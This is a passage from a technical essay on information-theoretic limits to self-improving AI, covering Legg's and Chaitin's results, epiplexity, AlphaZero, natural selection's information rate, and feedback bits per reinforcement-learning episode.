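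Legg's last result is that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which no one can prove that a given predictor learns all sequences up to that level. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all proofs, find one and print the predictor it describes. That predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the theorem. Legg estimates that the level is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. Beyond it, a system might build such a predictor but could not prove that it had.

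### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a model in the early 2010s in which evolution creates complexity without limit. The model has one organism, a program that prints a whole number and stops. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is a random program that takes the organism and outputs a changed version, and each extra bit in the mutation's length halves its probability. If the changed version prints a larger number than the organism, it replaces the organism.

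Chaitin compared fitness with $BB(N)$, the largest number that any program of up to $N$ bits can print before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. He worked out how many mutations the model needs to reach it:

| Method | Mutations to reach $BB(N)$, roughly | For $N = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trying programs at random, with no memory | $2^N$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Random mutations that build on each other | between $N^2$ and $N^3$ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
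| The best possible order of mutations | $N$ | 100 |

The proof uses a number called $\Omega$, the probability that a random program eventually stops. Its first $N$ binary digits are enough to calculate $BB(N)$. The organism carries an estimate of $\Omega$ that is too low, and mutation number $k$ adds $2^{-k}$ to it. The mutant stops and prints a larger number if the new estimate is still too low, but runs forever if it is too high. Trying $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ in order determines one more digit each time, so $N$ digits take $N$ attempts, the figure in the last row. If mutations are random, mutation $k$ has a probability of roughly $1/(k \log^2 k)$, and getting all of them up to $N$ takes about $N^2 \log^2 N$ attempts.

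Chaitin's model needs a way to tell which mutants run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs, so Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. The oracle supplies all the information about $\Omega$, at most one bit per answer, while random mutation only supplies the candidates. On a real computer, the best substitute would be a time limit, which would also reject slow programs that eventually stop, so Chaitin's growth rates would not carry over. His model is good evidence that random mutation can achieve a great deal with a sufficiently powerful evaluator, but it is not a counterexample to the bounds on sealed systems.

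### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) also uses Chaitin's model as an example. Its measures of complexity give random strings a low score, so a system cannot score well by collecting noise. The paper proves that a computable system whose adapted states keep growing more complex, in a stable way, must be undecidable. This means no general procedure can work out in advance when those states will appear, just as none can determine for every program whether it stops.

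The reason is similar to the one behind the $\log n$ bound. If a procedure could list the times at which adapted states appear, "the $n$th adapted state" would be a short, workable description of a supposedly complex object.

For the proof, López-Díaz and colleagues require that the system have infinitely many possible states, never enter a cycle, and hold in each state all the information needed to compute the next. No actual computer meets these conditions without an unlimited supply of extra memory. A sealed machine with one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so if it is deterministic it must eventually repeat itself, and running it until then would in principle reveal everything it will ever do. But $2^{8192}$ has 2,467 digits, so neither the cycle nor the complete forecast matters in practice.

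López-Díaz and colleagues treat mechanisms related to undecidability as candidates for promoting open-endedness. The theorem gives only weak support for this, because it shows that open-endedness requires undecidability, not that undecidability promotes it. Every general-purpose programming language allows programs whose behavior is undecidable, yet most programs written in such languages do nothing interesting. For AI systems that build successors, the theorem implies that nobody could fully forecast an open-ended process. It does not imply that such a process must occur or that it is impossible.

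### Can a fixed architecture be open-ended?

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) use the $\log n$ bound to argue that no fixed, closed architecture can be open-ended. Such an architecture has a finite description, a computable rule for moving from one state to the next, and a fixed starting state. Their key assumption, "persistent algorithmic novelty", is, in simplified form, that each successor must contain at least some positive number $c$ of bits that no program can work out from all the earlier systems. They note that this only needs to hold on average.

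If $c$ is 1 bit, describing the history of the first 1,000 successors takes at least 1,000 bits more than describing the history at the start. But the rule, the starting state and the number 1,000 determine the entire history, and encoding that number takes only about 20 bits. The gap between these figures grows with every generation, so a fixed closed architecture cannot satisfy the assumption for long.

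The proof is sound, but its assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. A system that added the result of a coin toss to each successor would satisfy persistent novelty without learning anything. A deterministic system that proved an important new theorem every day from fixed axioms would not satisfy it, because a short program could reproduce the system's whole history. So open-endedness in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for growing capability. Hegelich and colleagues do accept that a fixed program can produce endless apparent novelty, and that an individual successor may be simpler than its predecessor.

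Hegelich and colleagues list four things that could change to keep a system producing novelty: its language, its rules, its description of itself and the external information it receives. For a deterministic system, only external information works. If a fixed procedure rewrites the language or the rules, the starting state and the number of steps still determine the result. They acknowledge that this also applies to groups, since several fixed agents together form another fixed architecture.

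They then argue that the agents can escape by sharing an external memory of unlimited size. This memory keeps the group from running out of states and repeating itself, but it doesn't remove the $\log n$ bound, because deterministic agents and an initially empty memory still form a system with a short description. In their account, the new information comes from agents that notice different signals in the environment and pass them on. Without an environment, the memory would contain only what the agents could already compute.

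### Staying in the same computational class

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a different kind of limit. For a resource $A$ that answers certain questions, $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is the class of all yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with its help. If an agent revises itself by a computable procedure that uses only $A$, every problem-solving program it produces can solve only problems in $\mathcal{C}(A)$, even if the agent also rewrites the part of itself that makes the revisions.

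For an ordinary computer with no special resource, this means that self-revision will never produce a program that solves Turing's halting problem. Human programmers cannot write one either. The class already contains perfect chess and every other problem that any program can solve, since it places no limit on time or memory. The most powerful AI system imaginable belongs to the same class as a cheap laptop with unlimited extra memory. Lu says that the result does not limit practical improvement.

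Lu's more useful point is that the class can contain a solution that a learner has no way to identify. In one of his examples, a teacher chooses a rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The rule selects some of the three digits and answers 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. There are eight such rules, and any computer can run them all. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules still fit, one that selects the last two digits and one that selects only the first of the three. The question about 6 added no information, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined its answer. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers identify the rule.

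A sealed learner could study the eight rules forever without finding out which one the teacher had in mind, because it lacks 3 bits of information, not computing ability. This is the same limit as in the data-processing inequality, and it is a more realistic obstacle to a sealed AI system than the limits of its computational class.

### What it takes for a system to be closed

Legg's theorem and Lu's result also hold for systems that receive ordinary data, since both concern what a finished program can be or do. But any limit on what a chain of successors can add assumes that nothing relevant enters from outside. The $\log n$ bound excludes even random numbers, while the data-processing inequality and Levin's law allow them but exclude anything that carries information about the facts in question.

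Few real systems are closed in this way. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney estimates that human genes contain about $10^7$ bits of information, while a brain can learn about $10^9$ bits. The brain can learn a hundred times more than its genes supply because a child sees and hears the world. McCabe makes a similar point about machines and considers the issue moot because their real-world input is so complex. Nearly all of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed describe systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator. A model that trains only on its own unchecked outputs is much closer to a closed system.

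One commenter on the post about Kolmogorov complexity asks whether any such impossibility argument would also rule out evolution. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the universe is a closed system. Hegelich and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's observation that its algorithmic information would then not increase over time. Bacteria, brains and jet engines would all have appeared while adding at most the few bits needed to state how much time has passed. An argument that treated the $\log n$ bound as a limit on capability would therefore rule out things that already exist.

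The bounds also apply to people. Suppose a human civilisation lived for a million years in a sealed, windowless chamber where everything was deterministic. The shortest description of its libraries would hardly grow. Its mathematicians could still prove new theorems and its programmers could write faster software, but none of them could find out whether a star had exploded outside.

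## How computation makes existing information usable

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero suggests that a system can become much more capable without new information. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess without any human games. It started with the rules, a search procedure and a neural network with random weights. After nine hours of training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

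The training repeats four steps:

1. The network takes a position as input and outputs two estimates: how promising each move is, and how the game will probably end.
2. The program uses these estimates to guide a search of 800 simulated lines of play. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone.
3. The program plays the whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
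4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's estimates move closer to the search's choices and to the actual result.

The better network then guides the next search, which finds better moves. AlphaZero played 44 million games this way on 5,000 specialised chips, and overtook Stockfish after four hours. The finished program beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The training algorithm never changed, so this is weak self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, but it produced a long series of increasingly strong players.

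It is hard to say where AlphaZero's skill at chess came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, but the network has tens of millions of weights. The rules are an external signal, because they determine the result of every game and the network cannot change them. But the program had all the rules from the start, so training added no new facts. Training also uses random choices, but a short formula can supply numbers that are random enough. The rules, the algorithm and the number of training steps are therefore a short description of the finished network. As the data-processing inequality and similar laws measure information, AlphaZero gained almost none in training, although it went from random moves to superhuman play.

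### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the classical measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules and would gain nothing from AlphaZero's trained network. For an observer with limited computing power, having AlphaZero's algorithm is very different from having the network it produces after running for nine hours on 5,000 chips.

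They therefore define information relative to a time limit, $T$. Imagine sending someone a data set $X$ as a message in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The second part consists of the extra bits needed to specify the actual data, and it is shorter if the program gave them a high probability. Among all programs $P$ that run within the time limit, take the one that makes the whole message shortest on average:

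$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The two parts of the shortest message give the two measures:

- **Epiplexity** is the length of the best program, $|P^*|$. It measures the structure that the observer can learn.
- **Time-bounded entropy** is the average number of extra bits. It measures what still looks random to the observer.

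Suppose that a data set has a million bits and there are only three candidate programs:

| Program | Length (bits) | Extra bits | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 second |
| Uses many patterns in the data | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 | 1 hour |
| Simulates the exact process that produced the data | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 years |

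With a limit of one second, only the first program is fast enough, so the epiplexity is 100 bits and the data look like noise. With a limit of one day, the second program is the best choice and the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With no limit, the third program is the best choice and the epiplexity falls to 1,000 bits. Similarly, a short chess program that searches every possible game would never finish, so a player with limited time needs a large network that stores many patterns.

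How much an observer can learn from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns from simulated market crises. The model sees only the simulated prices and has to discover the patterns in them. If it also receives the simulator's code and has enough compute to run it, there may be almost nothing left to learn.

Data can also have a short description and still contain almost nothing learnable. Encryption software, for example, can stretch a 256-bit secret key into a million bits that look random. The output has tiny Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can reproduce it from the key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer with a realistic amount of time, the output has close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators of this kind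 exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

The theoretical results are much weaker for data with high epiplexity. Under a similar assumption, such data exist, but their guaranteed epiplexity grows only with the logarithm of the data's size, which is about 20 for a million bits. The evidence that real data contain far more comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

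Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. As a network trains, they record its loss, the number of bits it would need to encode each new piece of data before training on it. The estimate of epiplexity is the area between this curve and its final level:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

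$Z_i$ is a piece of training data, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the finished network. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 symbols, with losses of 5, 3, 2.2 and 2 bits per symbol, and the finished network's loss is 2 bits per symbol. The batches exceed that final loss by 3, 1, 0.2 and 0 bits per symbol. Multiplying each excess by 1,000 symbols and adding the results gives an estimate of 4,200 bits.

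The curve never falls for coin tosses and drops to its final level almost immediately for a simple repeating pattern, so in both cases there is little area between the curve and its final level. The area is large only if the curve keeps falling for a long time as the network finds more patterns that improve its predictions.

Finzi and colleagues call this estimate crude. They also use a more rigorous method, which is usually two to ten times slower. It trains a "student" network on data from a "teacher" network and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The crude estimates are typically several times larger, but both methods tend to rank data sets in the same order, so comparisons between data sets are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

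### Three apparent paradoxes

The first paradox, which AlphaZero raises, is that a deterministic calculation supposedly cannot add information. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have only eight possible combinations, so eight bits can specify a rule. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps from many starting rows, then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the final row from the starting row.

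| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its final level | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules have descriptions of the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced a lot of structure that the networks could learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but it does not always do so. AlphaZero succeeded partly because good play in chess has patterns that a network can learn. If the best moves in a game looked as random as the output of rule 30, millions of games of self-play would probably achieve very little, even if the game's rules were short.

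The second paradox is that the order of the data makes no difference in classical information theory, but it can matter when time is limited. In the classical theory, learning $X$ and then $Y$ provides as much information as learning $Y$ and then $X$. But with limited time, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers and very hard to recover them from their product.

Finzi and colleagues showed a similar effect with records of online chess games. They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million weights on about 5 billion characters. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out by tracking the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the networks had to infer how the players had reached it. The second version was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, except with little compute, when epiplexity was about the same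 for both.

The researchers then trained networks of both kinds on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well on difficult chess puzzles. But the networks that had seen the final position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, even though only the order of the records had differed.

The third paradox concerns the claim that a model cannot learn more from data than the process that generated the data contains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the counterexample of a model that predicts the murderer's name in a detective story just before the detective reveals it. The model has to solve the case, which the author did not have to do, because an author can pick the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

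Finzi and colleagues tested the same idea by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the network. To predict the final row as well as possible, the network had to infer the hidden cells from the parts of that row it had already seen. It learned to do this, although the program that generated the data only ran the rule forwards and contained no procedure for inferring causes. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells.

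This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on human writing can never do more than the writers did. It does not show how much more such a model can do, because five hidden cells allow only 32 possibilities.

### Accessible information

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a simpler way to separate stored information from usable information. Exactly one position in a list of $n$ is marked, and every position is equally likely to be the marked one. The full list shows where the mark is, but the observer has time to inspect only $b$ positions.

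Suppose there are 1,024 positions, so the uncertainty at the start is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If the observer inspects 512 of them, there is a 50% chance of finding the mark, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise 512 positions remain, which leaves 9 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 4.5 bits, so the inspection provides 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 bits. The general formula is

$$I_b = \log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b),$$

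which gives these values for larger and smaller budgets:

| Positions inspected | Chance of finding the mark | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 256 | 25% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 768 | 75% | 2 | 8 |
| 1,023 | 99.9% | 0 | 10 |

After 1,023 inspections, the observer knows where the mark is even if none of them found it, because only one position remains. The list contained all 10 bits throughout, and a larger inspection budget only made more of them available to the observer.

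Zenil and colleagues extend the idea from inspecting positions to any kind of computation. Let $M$ be the thing the observer wants to know, $D$ the available data, and $\mathcal{A}_b$ the set of procedures that a budget of $b$ allows. In slightly simplified notation, the accessible information is the most that any of these procedures can extract:

$$I_b^{\text{acc}}(M;D) = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}_b} I(M; A(D))$$

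As the computation budget grows, this quantity can rise or stay level, but by the data-processing inequality it can never exceed $I(M;D)$, the information about $M$ that the data contain.

The rules of chess fix the best first move, so there is no uncertainty about it in the classical sense, and the mutual information is zero for every observer. The measure works if $D$ is instead a randomly chosen position and $M$ is the best move in it. The position and the rules determine the move completely, but an untrained network extracts hardly any of this information, while AlphaZero extracts a great deal. Accessible information concerns a specific question, whereas epiplexity counts every pattern the observer can learn, useful or not.

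### Learnable structure can be useless

Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, mastered chess, Go and shogi, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, however much structure it has absorbed.

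A better predictor can have lower epiplexity. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly, and the other wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, the direct approach worked better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule itself and no longer needed the patterns. Scoring successors by epiplexity would therefore have favored the worse network.

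Some evidence links epiplexity to usefulness. In a comparison of equally large samples of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. They may well be right, but the comparison covers only three kinds of data, and text differs from images in many other ways.

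Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measured epiplexity in language models that invent coding problems and train on their own solutions. Epiplexity fluctuated strongly from round to round instead of rising steadily. They warn that the measure has not yet been widely validated and cannot replace tests of model performance.

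### Information that costs too much to extract

An answer can follow from the available data and still take too much computation to find. In the experiment with hidden cells, the computing power the network needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if it was checking every possibility. With 100 hidden cells, there would be about $10^{30}$ possibilities. Modern encryption relies on the same kind of growth. Often only one key turns an encrypted message into readable text, so the message determines its own content, but trying every key would take far too long.

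Zenil and colleagues make a related point about programs that search without end. A short program could go through all possible proofs one after another, and in a sense its description already covers everything it will ever find, but nobody can use a result until the search has reached it.

Epiplexity accounts for only some of the resources that learning requires. Its definition limits how long the best program may run, but not how long it takes to find that program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) therefore describes epiplexity as a measure of the structure available in principle, and treats the resources needed to learn that structure as a separate subject. Estimates from training curves include the computing time of the training run, but not that of the failed attempts before it.

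For AI systems that build successors, the computation required may matter more than the theoretical limit. A much better training algorithm could follow entirely from known mathematics, yet be as hard to find as an encryption key. AlphaZero shows that computation can sometimes find good solutions from known rules, but board games are unusually favourable because the program could play a complete game in seconds and learn the result with certainty.

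### Deriving consequences and observing facts

Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a system can keep learning. It can compute more, which reveals consequences of what it already has, or it can make new observations, which change what it has. The examples below show how much depends on where the answer comes from:

| Question | What determines the answer | Can a sealed system find out? |
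|---|---|---|
| Does a theorem follow from certain axioms? | The axioms | Yes, if it can find a proof |
| What is the best move in a chess position? | The rules | Yes, at least approximately |
| Does a new sorting algorithm need fewer steps? | The algorithm | Yes, by analysing or running it |
| What side effects does a new drug have? | Human bodies | Only as far as its stored data reveal them |
| Does a new training method produce a better model? | The code, the training data and the test | Only if it has all three and enough computing power |

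The first three questions leave room for a lot of improvement. For example, a sealed AI system could make its own code faster, then use the faster code to search for further improvements.

The drug's side effects, by contrast, depend on details of human biology that nobody has fully recorded. If the system's data do not contain the relevant facts, a more intelligent successor will not find them by thinking longer. It may make better use of old clinical trials and suggest which trial to run next, but someone still has to test the drug on patients.

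The training experiment is an intermediate case. A training run is a computation, so a machine with the code, the data, the test and enough chips could find the result without contact with the outside world. But a large run may need thousands of chips, and usually no known shortcut predicts its result reliably. An AI system on a single computer therefore has to wait for a laboratory to do the run and gets the result from outside, as it would a measurement. If the test also depends on how well the new model helps real users, even unlimited computing power would not be enough to find the result.

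Simulations can replace some experiments. Physicists, for example, use programs called event generators to simulate particle collisions. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes such simulations as turning implicit structure into a form that a learner with limited computing power can use. Simulations are reliable only where the theory behind them is right. If real collisions produce a particle that the theory leaves out, that particle will never appear in the simulation, however many collisions the computer runs. A simulation may show how strongly a drug binds to a known protein, but it will miss a side effect involving a protein that the model leaves out.

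## How fast selection gathers information from the environment

Natural selection tests organisms directly in their surroundings, whereas a simulated drug trial misses whatever its model leaves out. Suppose one of two equally likely antibiotics, A or B, is about to reach a colony of bacteria. Half of the cells resist only A, and the other half resist only B. Nobody could tell from the cells' DNA which antibiotic is coming. Afterwards, every survivor resists the one that came, so a biologist could identify it from any survivor's DNA. Selection has raised the mutual information between a random cell's DNA and the identity of the antibiotic from 0 to 1 bit.

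This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which applies only if the new generation depends on the facts solely through the old generation. Here the antibiotic also affects the new generation directly, by killing half of the cells. Those deaths added the information, though random mutation may have supplied the two variants.

### A genome as a record of its environment

*Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) defines a genome's physical complexity as the amount of information it holds about its environment, so the same DNA can have different physical complexity in different places. For example, the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a physical complexity of almost a million base pairs in the nasal passages, where it thrives, and close to zero in most other places, where it dies.

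They measured this quantity in Avida, using programs built from 28 kinds of instruction. They checked how many instructions would work equally well at each position, then corrected for combinations of mutations. Standish later applied a similar method to Tierra.

In one run with program length fixed at 100 instructions, the physical complexity of the dominant program rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions over 203 generations that included a major innovation. Each instruction is one of 28 possibilities and carries $\log_2 28 \approx 4.8$ bits, so the gain was about 27 bits, or 0.13 bits per generation. The estimate is rough, because leaving beneficial mutations out of the calculation reduced the gain to 3 instructions.

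Adami and colleagues compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Each mutation is like a random measurement of the environment, and selection keeps only the informative ones. They argue that physical complexity therefore cannot fall in the long run if the environment stays fixed, the population is large and asexual, and each program's success depends only on its own code. Tierra doesn't meet the last condition, because its programs can use their neighbours' code. That could explain why Standish found that complexity fell there.

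The same reasoning predicts a limit to how much information a genome can gain from its environment. The environment contains only so much information, and selection can add only the part that affects reproduction. Once the genome contains all of that, no mutation can add more. Adami and colleagues write that "simple environments spawn only simple genomes". But reaching the limit can take many generations. Lenski's bacteria were still getting fitter after 50,000 generations in flasks that he had deliberately kept simple.

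### How much one choice can convey

Suppose an AI laboratory trains $N$ candidate successors and a test picks one. Let $C$ be the list of candidates, $K$ the number of the winner, and $V$ the facts that determine the test's verdict. Then

$$I(V; C_K \mid C) \le I(V; K \mid C) \le H(K \mid C) \le \log_2 N.$$

The first quantity is the information that the winner $C_K$ carries about $V$, for someone who already has the list. It cannot exceed the information that the number $K$ carries about $V$, because the list and $K$ together determine the winner. That information cannot exceed $H(K \mid C)$, the uncertainty about $K$ before the test, which is at most $\log_2 N$ bits for a choice among $N$ options. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this result and gives the example of choosing among eight training runs, which brings in at most three bits.

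The limit applies only when the laboratory learns which candidate won and nothing else. If it also sees every candidate's full score, it can learn more.

A pass-or-fail test has two outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit. It conveys less when the outcome is predictable. If a candidate passes with probability $p$, the limit is

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

This equals 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. A test that almost every candidate passes gives as little information as one that almost every candidate fails.

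Selection can produce a large improvement even when it gathers little information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. No general rule relates bits to improvement, although some problems have their own. In Zhu and Van Roy's example of an endless row of switches, each point of average score requires at least 2.9 bits of information about the switches.

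### Speed limits in biology

In 1995 Robert Worden applied similar reasoning to whole species. He concluded that if each pair of parents has $N$ offspring and two survive to breed, a species can gain at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation in the long run, which is 1 bit for 4 offspring and 3 bits for 16. He counted information in observable traits, not in DNA. For example, a species gains one bit if it starts with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and ends with only blue-eyed ones.

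Actual rates could be far lower. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The chance that all 40 bits arise together is about one in a trillion, so he splits the process into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% in fitness. Even if one in 16 animals already has the right variant for a stage, that variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

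The limit depends only on the number of offspring. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that some organisms face enormous selection pressure. A fish that lays a million eggs, for example, would have a limit of about 19 bits. The essay also objects that Worden ignores cultural inheritance and genetic engineering. This second objection matters more for a comparison with AI.

#### Why sex can make selection faster

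The physicist David MacKay challenged Worden's limit in 1999. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but with sexual reproduction it can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits, or about 10,000 for a genome of 100 million positions.

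For example, random genomes with 10,000 positions, each equally likely to be good or bad, have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores much of the variation, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. Without mating, copies of the best genome take over, and further gains depend on new mutations.

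Choosing which half of a population to keep can convey much more than one bit. A breeder who keeps 1,000 out of 2,000 animals chooses among about $2^{1994}$ possible groups, so the choice could convey up to about 1,994 bits. Mating lets a single descendant inherit the results of many of these choices.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states from what they would be without selection. In a population of size $N$, this information grows per generation by at most

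$$k N C, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g.$$

Here $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$, and $w_g$ is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. $C$ is averaged over the states the population might be in. The factor $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average number, $C$ is 1 bit. For 1,000 individuals, the limit is then 1,000 or 2,000 bits per generation, depending on $k$.

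Populations get close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If only carriers of one variant may breed, every choice of a parent conveys the same bit, and the old limit of one bit per unit of $C$ applies again. Weak selection can maintain a lot of information across many genes. In one simulation with 1,000 genes, selection maintained 0.088 bits per gene, or 88 bits in total.

Worden rejects MacKay's $\sqrt{G}$ result because fitness is rarely a sum of independent contributions. For example, a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails. This is a strong objection to MacKay's result, but the limit that Hledík and colleagues prove does not assume additive fitness. Their limit is only an upper bound, however. They calculate that selection could in theory have put 600 million bits into the human genome in a million generations, but they think it unlikely that this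 happened.

Worden also concludes that, if his limit holds, two million years of rapid human brain growth added at most a few percent to the design information that primate brains already had. Most of the growth must then have come from more of the same circuitry. The argument relies on the disputed limit, but it illustrates how small a change in information could accompany a large change in capability.

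#### A 25-megabyte limit that failed

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate how much information selection can maintain against copying errors. He assumed that mammals gain at most about one bit per generation, that copying errors change one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. These assumptions seemed to imply that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

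Yudkowsky's simulation did not confirm the result, and he later advised readers in a note not to cite the calculation. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the calculation went wrong because one death can remove several harmful mutations, since the individuals with the most mutations tend to die first. If the average genome has $n$ harmful mutations, removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about $\sqrt{n}$. Under ideal conditions, with random mating and perfect selection, the amount of information that selection can maintain grows with $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the error rate. For an error rate of one in 100 million, that would be far more than the three billion bases in the human genome.

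In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection. If a programmer makes $K$ deliberate corrections to a program, while random changes and automatic rules produce the rest, the finished program can have far more than $K$ bits that matter to how it works. Yudkowsky partly agreed. When a gene is duplicated and the copy then mutates, the organism can have two useful proteins, although selection supplied much less information than the two genes contain.

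### Bits per training episode

Information can be counted the same way in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. If the reward records only success or failure, each attempt provides at most one bit, however long it is. By contrast, a model that learns by predicting text gets feedback on every token (a word or part of a word).

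Toby Ord estimates the size of the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, but the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, so a token provides about 3 bits for most of training. Episodes of mathematical reasoning often exceed 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that long software tasks take about a million.

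The table below shows what a model could learn from a billion tokens, assuming that each predicted token provides 3 bits, that a pass-or-fail test has even odds, and that an experiment takes a million tokens to plan and analyse and returns 1,000 measurements with 5 bits of new, relevant information each.

| Source of feedback | What a billion tokens pay for | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1 billion predictions | 3 billion bits |
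| Pass-or-fail tasks of 10,000 tokens | 100,000 episodes | 100,000 bits |
| Pass-or-fail tasks of a million tokens | 1,000 episodes | 1,000 bits |
| Research experiments | 1,000 experiments | 5 million bits |

The figure for experiments is the least certain. A thousand points on a smooth training curve are mostly redundant, so they may contain only a few dozen useful bits. The table also leaves out the cost of the experiments. If a laboratory recorded only whether each new method beat the old one, the last row would fall to 1,000 bits.

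More detailed rewards could help reinforcement learning too. A 32-bit score can provide at most 32 bits of information per episode, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes an experiment that fits the low estimates. The company trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model received at most 320,000 bits. Training only three million added numbers, and leaving the model's eight billion weights unchanged, worked as well as training all the weights. The improvement therefore required only a small change to the model. The result does not confirm the figure of one bit per attempt, because three million numbers can store much more than 320,000 bits.

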